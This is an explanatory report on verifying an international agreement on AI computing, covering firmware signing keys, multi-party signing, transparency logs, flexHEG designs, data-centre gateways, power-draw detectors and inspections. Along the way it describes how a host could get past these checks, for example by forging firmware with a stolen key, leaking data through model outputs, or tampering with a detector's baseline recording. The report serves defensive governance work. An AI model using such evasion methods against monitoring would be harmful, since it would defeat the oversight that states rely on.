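China also has its own AI chips, from companies such as Huawei and Cambricon, and in 2025 it reportedly planned to triple production in 2026. An agreement that covered only Nvidia's chips would leave out a growing share of China's computing power. But if Huawei signed the governance firmware for its own chips, American officials would have to trust a company that China's government could compel. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, and the United States has long restricted Huawei's telecoms equipment over fears of espionage.

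| Chips | The host's main worry | The verifier's main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips in the United States | A rival might steal the key and sabotage the chips | The US government might order Nvidia to sign firmware that hides violations |
| Nvidia chips in China | Nvidia's firmware might contain hidden functions | China might steal the key or tamper with the chips |
| Huawei chips in China | A rival might steal the key and sabotage the chips | China's government might order Huawei to sign firmware that hides violations |

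If the two governments agreed that each country's companies would sign firmware for their own chips, each government could order its companies to falsify the reports from its own data centres, and each would know that the other could do the same. The arrangement might still look fair, since both sides would give up the same amount of control.

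## What could back up or replace a single vendor's key?

For chips already sold, nothing can fully replace the vendor's key, because the fixed code inside them accepts any firmware signed with that key. Guarding the key better would make theft less likely, and public records would make secret misuse easier to notice. But only new chips could be built to refuse an update until several governments had signed it. A verifier checking old chips without trusting the vendor would have to rely mostly on evidence from outside the chip, such as network traffic, power use and inspections.

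### Guarding the key

The easiest improvement would be to guard the existing key better. Nvidia could program its hardware security modules to sign firmware only when, say, three of five named employees approve the request with their own smart cards. Each would first compare the hash on the module's screen with the hash of the release that engineers had tested. One bribed employee, or an intruder with one administrator's password, could then not get a file signed. The signature would look the same as before, so every chip already sold would accept it. Nvidia doesn't publish how it guards its firmware keys and may already do this.

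Carmakers commonly keep their signing keys in hardware security modules, according to *Automotive HSMs* (2026), but the security of a whole fleet still depends on how strictly the company controls the keys. Requiring several people to approve each signature fails if they stop paying attention. Lapsus$ exploited that kind of inattention by sending repeated login requests, and staff who approve firmware every week could become just as careless. The modules can also have flaws. A hardware-security expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every module they had got hold of. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated a highly certified security module from Intel.

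Custody also does nothing about a government that orders Nvidia to sign something, since all five employees work for the same company.

### Several signers

Multi-party signing gives keys to separate organisations. Suppose that Nvidia, an American agency and a Chinese agency each hold one, and a chip runs only firmware that at least two of them have signed. Assume that each key has an independent 5% chance of compromise during the agreement. A forger needs at least two keys:

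- The chance of getting exactly two is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.7125%.
- The chance of getting all three is 0.05³, or 0.0125%.

The total is 0.725%, about a seventh of the risk with a single key.

This works only if the keys fail separately. If all three organisations bought the same model of security module, one flaw could expose every key at once. If the chance of that is 1%, the risk under the two-of-three rule rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00725, or about 1.7%. Requiring all three signatures would still leave a risk of at least 1%.

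Requiring more signatures also gives each signer more power to block an urgent fix. The last column of this table is based on a 10% chance that each signer will be unavailable or refuse to sign in the week a serious flaw needs repair.

| Signatures required | Forgery risk, independent keys | Forgery risk with a 1% shared flaw | Chance that the fix is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only key | 5% | 5.95% | 10% |
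| Any two of three | 0.725% | 1.72% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.0125% | 1.01% | 27.1% |

The signers may share other weaknesses. If they all sign a file from Nvidia's build computers without inspecting it, malicious code in that file gets every signature without anyone stealing a key. A broken signature check, like the one in AMD's processors, could also let malicious code through, however many signers there are.

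On these invented figures, requiring two of three signatures looks best, but China would probably reject it. If the American government can compel Nvidia to sign, it controls both Nvidia's signature and the American agency's, which is enough to approve any update. In *Part III* of their reports on flexHEG, a proposed design for governable AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect major states to insist on something close to a veto. Their basic scheme requires every approver to sign each update. One drawback is that the approver least worried about a risk decides whether a new rule against it can pass.

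A veto is most dangerous in an emergency. An approver that was secretly exploiting a flaw in the firmware could refuse to sign the fix. Updates in this scheme also expire after perhaps three months, so that nobody can stay on old rules, which means a refusal could eventually lock every chip. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state that had found a way around the lock on its own chips could refuse to sign in order to shut down everyone else's.

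Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of approvers extend the life of the current version. The chips would keep running, but the flaw in that version would remain. If an extension needed too few signatures, one approver could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. They propose keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to approve conflicting versions, but they leave the details to later research.

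### Why an old chip can't insist on a second signature

Suppose Nvidia tries to add a second signer to chips it has already sold:

1. Nvidia signs version 9 of the firmware, which contains a new rule. Later versions will need a signature from an international body as well as Nvidia's.
2. The chip's fixed code checks Nvidia's signature and starts version 9. From then on, version 9 refuses to install anything that lacks the second signature.
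3. A host with Nvidia's stolen key writes firmware without the rule, labels it version 10 and signs it. The host turns the chip off, puts the file where the chip looks for firmware at start-up, and turns it on again.
4. The fixed code runs before any firmware does. It finds a valid Nvidia signature and starts the forged version, so version 9 never gets the chance to object.

The second signature is therefore useful only while nobody misuses the first key, which is when the verifier needs it least.

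No step in the documented start-up of an H100 involves a second party. The Foundation Security Processor's firmware checks one public key and one signature on the next piece of code. Some Ampere firmware carries multiple signatures, but they don't appear to come from different organisations.

Nvidia could presumably change the security processor's firmware so that it requires a second signature on everything it loads. This would help if Nvidia signs the security processor's firmware with a separate key and a thief had only the key for what it loads. Nvidia hasn't said whether it uses separate keys. A thief with the key for the security processor's firmware could remove the new check and any others in that firmware.

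Nvidia could split its existing private key so that each signature needs two parties, without changing the chip. Take the toy RSA key from earlier, with public numbers 33 and 3 and private number 7. Nvidia could keep 2 and give 5 to an international body, since 2 + 5 = 7. To sign the hash 14, Nvidia raises it to the power 2, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 31. The international body does the same with the power 5 and gets 23. Multiplying the two remainders gives 713, which leaves a remainder of 20 when divided by 33. The whole key would have produced the same signature, so the chip would accept it. Cryptographers have developed versions of this for full-size keys, including some in which any two of three holders can sign.

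Splitting the key would protect an honest Nvidia from future thieves, but it wouldn't reassure a rival that suspects Nvidia itself. Nvidia has had the whole key since before it sold the chips, and it can't prove that it has destroyed every copy. A copy stolen years ago would also still work.

A verifier can more easily add a second signer on its own side. It could accept only firmware hashes that a joint body had approved, regardless of what Nvidia's list contained. This wouldn't stop forged firmware from running, and it would depend on the attestation report being accurate.

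### Making secret releases harder

A transparency log is a public list that anyone can read and add to under agreed rules, but nobody can delete entries without being noticed. Nvidia would enter the hash of every firmware release. The log's operator combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single root hash represents the whole list. Changing any old entry changes the root. Proving that a particular release is in a log of a million entries takes only about 20 hashes, because each round of pairing halves the number left.

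The operator could still show one list to Washington and another to Beijing. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), which applies the same technique to hardware benchmarks, explains that a root hash alone doesn't prevent this. The usual defence is to have independent witnesses countersign the root. If both governments accept only a root signed by the same witnesses, the operator needs the witnesses' help to maintain two lists.

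A log would address the danger that the US government orders Nvidia to sign special firmware for a few American data centres. The verifier would reject any chip whose reported firmware hash wasn't in the log, so Nvidia would have to publish the special version's hash and explain what it was for. This could work with old chips, because the verifier does the checking, but the check would be only as reliable as the chips' attestation reports.

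The log wouldn't rule out other signatures made with Nvidia's key. Petrie and Aarne note that anyone can prove a signature exists by producing it, but proving that one doesn't exist would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the key.

Checking firmware against a public ledger isn't technically difficult. *Decentralized Firmware Integrity Verification for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Ethereum Blockchain* (Hossain and Altarawneh, 2026) describes a working prototype that stores firmware hashes on a test version of Ethereum's public ledger and checks files against them. Entries in such a ledger are hard to erase, though a thief who controlled the publisher's account could presumably add a false one.

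A hash also doesn't reveal what the firmware does. To find out, experts from each side would need to read the source code and confirm that Nvidia built the released file from it. A reproducible build makes the second step possible. Nvidia would fix the version of every build tool and leave out details such as the time of day, so that the same source code always produces the same file, bit for bit. American and Chinese experts would then build the file separately. If both got the hash recorded in the log, each would know that Nvidia hadn't added anything after the review.

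Checking a build by repeating it and comparing hashes is easier for firmware than for AI models. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that repeating a training run on clean machines doesn't produce an identical model, so a hash mismatch proves nothing.

Reviewers could still miss a deliberate flaw. Aarne and Petrie mention the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two published American encryption standards. They suggest that designers justify each choice to the other side, which would make a choice with a hidden purpose harder to defend. For existing chips, that would mean showing Nvidia's firmware code to Chinese experts. Nvidia could do this in a guarded room without letting anyone copy the code, but both the company and the US government would probably resist.

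### Designs for new chips

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would add a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an AI chip. The processor, a small computer with a published design, would check what the chip does against agreed rules. The enclosure would surround the hardware and reveal tampering or respond to it, in the most extreme version by destroying the chip with a surge of voltage.

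The guarantee processor would install an update only if enough different approvers had validly signed it. Petrie and Aarne would let the required number vary, so that adjusting a limit within an agreed range might need fewer signatures than replacing the whole system. An update could also change who approves later updates. Designers would need to put this check in the code that runs first at start-up, or a forged version could skip it, just as on an old chip.

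If rival blocs couldn't agree on one guarantee processor, Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two, one designed and made by each bloc. The device would lock if their outputs differed, so a hidden function in one would achieve nothing unless the other had it too. They think states might tolerate an extra cost of 10% instead of 5%. But Petrie and Aarne warn that each additional processor may give someone another way to sabotage the chip. Either bloc could lock the device by making its own processor give a wrong answer.

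Petrie's embedded off-switch spreads the lock across the whole AI chip. Thousands of tiny "security blocks" would each control an essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data. Every block has an allowance of zero when the power comes on. To start working, it needs a licence signed for a random number it has just generated, and the allowance then falls with each operation.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Since the regulator's public key is part of the wiring, the vendor's firmware key gives no control over the licences. Petrie would also give some blocks a different signature scheme, or none, in case someone breaks the main one.

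According to Ansari, flexHEG's single processor is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. The off-switches are highly redundant, but they are exposed across the chip's surface with no protective boundary. In April 2026 he classed both designs as needing further research. Petrie and Aarne estimated that an outside effort to develop flexHEG would cost $10 million to $100 million, and that deployment could follow within two to four years if it proved easy to integrate.

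### Adding a guarantee processor to old servers

A flexHEG device doesn't have to be inside the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne consider several places for one in an existing server:

| Location | What the device could observe | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| In place of the network card | Data passing between servers, and perhaps the AI chip's memory | Large cloud companies have their own custom cards and would find them costly to replace |
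| In place of the server's management module | Power use and other information about the board, and perhaps the AI chip's memory | The main flow of data doesn't pass through it, so a host could more easily feed it false readings |
| In a spare expansion slot | The AI chip's memory | Nvidia's confidential-computing mode blocked outside devices from reading memory when they wrote |

They favour the network card, because a training run spread over many servers has to send its data through it. The card would miss some traffic, though, because in Nvidia's larger systems 72 chips in a rack can exchange data over Nvidia's own links.

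A host with Nvidia's stolen firmware key couldn't reprogram the new device if someone other than Nvidia signed its firmware. But Nvidia might be the signer, since one of the existing cards Petrie and Aarne suggest examining is Nvidia's own ConnectX. The device might also have to rely on the AI chip to read the chip's memory, in which case forged firmware on the chip could return false contents. Traffic between servers is harder to fake because the other servers have to be able to use it.

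### Recording what leaves the data centre

The remaining methods treat the AI chip as a black box, so they work on old chips and don't depend on who signed the firmware. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded that states couldn't yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after about five years of serious effort. That estimate is encouraging because they deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that companies will be able to train large models across many small sites. One scheme they describe would put simple monitoring hardware in data centres and build a separate, jointly verified data centre to run checks on secret material without revealing it.

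The most detailed recent design for the monitoring hardware comes from Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Every cable connecting the data centre to the outside world would pass through a gateway, which works like this:

1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet's address label where a host could hide a message. It also sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry one.
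2. It computes hashes of the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The host keeps the contents.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The host has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the work and compares the results.

The verifier can check a random sample of the host's records instead of all of them. If the host has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one misreported record.

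Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Each can observe them through optical splitters, passive components that divide the light in a cable to copy the signal. Where the gateway needs random numbers, both sides contribute, so neither can choose the result. This design avoids relying on a chip that both sides must trust. A 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which Cankaya and colleagues cite, found that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker.

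Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts costing less than the labour. They have simulated some of the functions in software but haven't yet tested the hardware.

The gateway is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving, so it wouldn't detect a forbidden training run whose results stayed in the building. A host could also hide data in the small variations between an AI model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word) could get through this way. In the worst case, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second would leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

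Baker and colleagues would also place taps inside the data centre, between servers or even between individual chips. These could reveal a secret training run in progress. However, tapping all the traffic would require changes to advanced hardware that is often proprietary or in the same package as the AI chip. The taps would also be useless on encrypted traffic unless the host shared the keys.

### Re-running sampled work

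Data can leak through a model's answers because two runs can differ slightly even without tampering. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits. A host can hide data in the differences that a verifier tolerates.

A check that reruns an AI model may not need to tolerate small differences in the outputs. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Nvidia chips can reproduce a model's outputs exactly, without slowing down, if the software avoids one type of operation whose order varies. The host has to record details such as the chip model, the exact version of the AI model and how the work was divided among chips.

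Training is harder to repeat exactly. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in training systems tuned for speed. It instead compares the adjustments made to the model at selected steps and accepts differences up to a limit based on honest runs. Such a limit could again leave a little room for cheating.

Re-running a host's declared work can't reveal a second job that the host left out. Baker and colleagues add that a host might fabricate records of training that never took place, to account for time its chips spent on something else. If the verifier re-runs the work on Nvidia chips, a hidden function in those chips could affect the check as well. The host could convert its code to run on chips that the verifier trusts, but simulating an Nvidia chip in software could cost around 10,000 times as much as using a real one.

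### Measuring power

A chip's electricity use can reveal undeclared work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. He gave a detector examples of only the permitted activity, which was answering prompts and sitting idle, and it flagged anything that looked different. During a day of testing, it caught all 188 complete episodes of training he had hidden among the permitted work, typically within three seconds.

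Earlier detectors learned from examples of forbidden training and did worse against unfamiliar disguises. One built by Rahman and Tajdari fell to 43% detection against a disguise it hadn't been trained on, according to Kimpson.

Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is good for one chip, but at the same rate a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier would have to look for many chips raising the alarm together, which a large training run ought to cause. One false alarm is also too few to estimate the rate well, and Kimpson used a very small AI model, with 168 million parameters.

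The initial recording is the weakest point. The verifier makes it on the host's own chip, and the host could secretly run some training at the same time. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recording used to set the alarm threshold made the detector miss one kind of hidden training. The detector also raised no extra false alarms that might have warned the verifier. If forged firmware did the extra work from the beginning, the detector might treat it as normal.

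Baker and colleagues would use power readings to check whether the declared jobs account for all the computing that the chips appear to have done. A small margin of error might require a sensor on every chip, or millions of sensors. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

### Seals, cameras and inspectors

All these methods depend on the host not tampering with the equipment. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing seals and enclosures to AI servers would take 2 to 10 person-years of work and could be finished in one to three years. Data centres already have security cameras, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says inspectors would probably install their own. It rates joint monitoring of a site's fences and entrances as highly feasible within two years.

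Chip failures make it hard to keep enclosures sealed. Cankaya and colleagues use data from Meta to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 chips would average about one failure every 29 days. Not every failure would require opening the rack, but each repair would give the host a chance to tamper. Smaller enclosures would need opening less often, though a data centre would need many more of them. Seals and cameras also can't detect forged firmware that arrives over a network cable.

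If no method gives enough assurance, the verifier can require the chips to be switched off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty article that would require operators to do this, with continued checks that the AI hardware stayed off. Shutdown needs no new technology and works on chips of any age, but the host loses the use of them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider complete shutdown a reliable last resort for monitored sites, because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one place.

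Hidden sites are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, roughly enough for 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. Epoch AI used public records, permits and satellite images to locate the buildings housing only 15% of the world's AI chips, although it looked only for large sites.

Smaller sites leave fewer traces, so a verifier would depend more on people. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the methods closest to ready for use, partly because large AI projects involve many potential witnesses (Google listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models). But they warn that AI could take over much of the engineering, leaving fewer people who know enough to report a violation.
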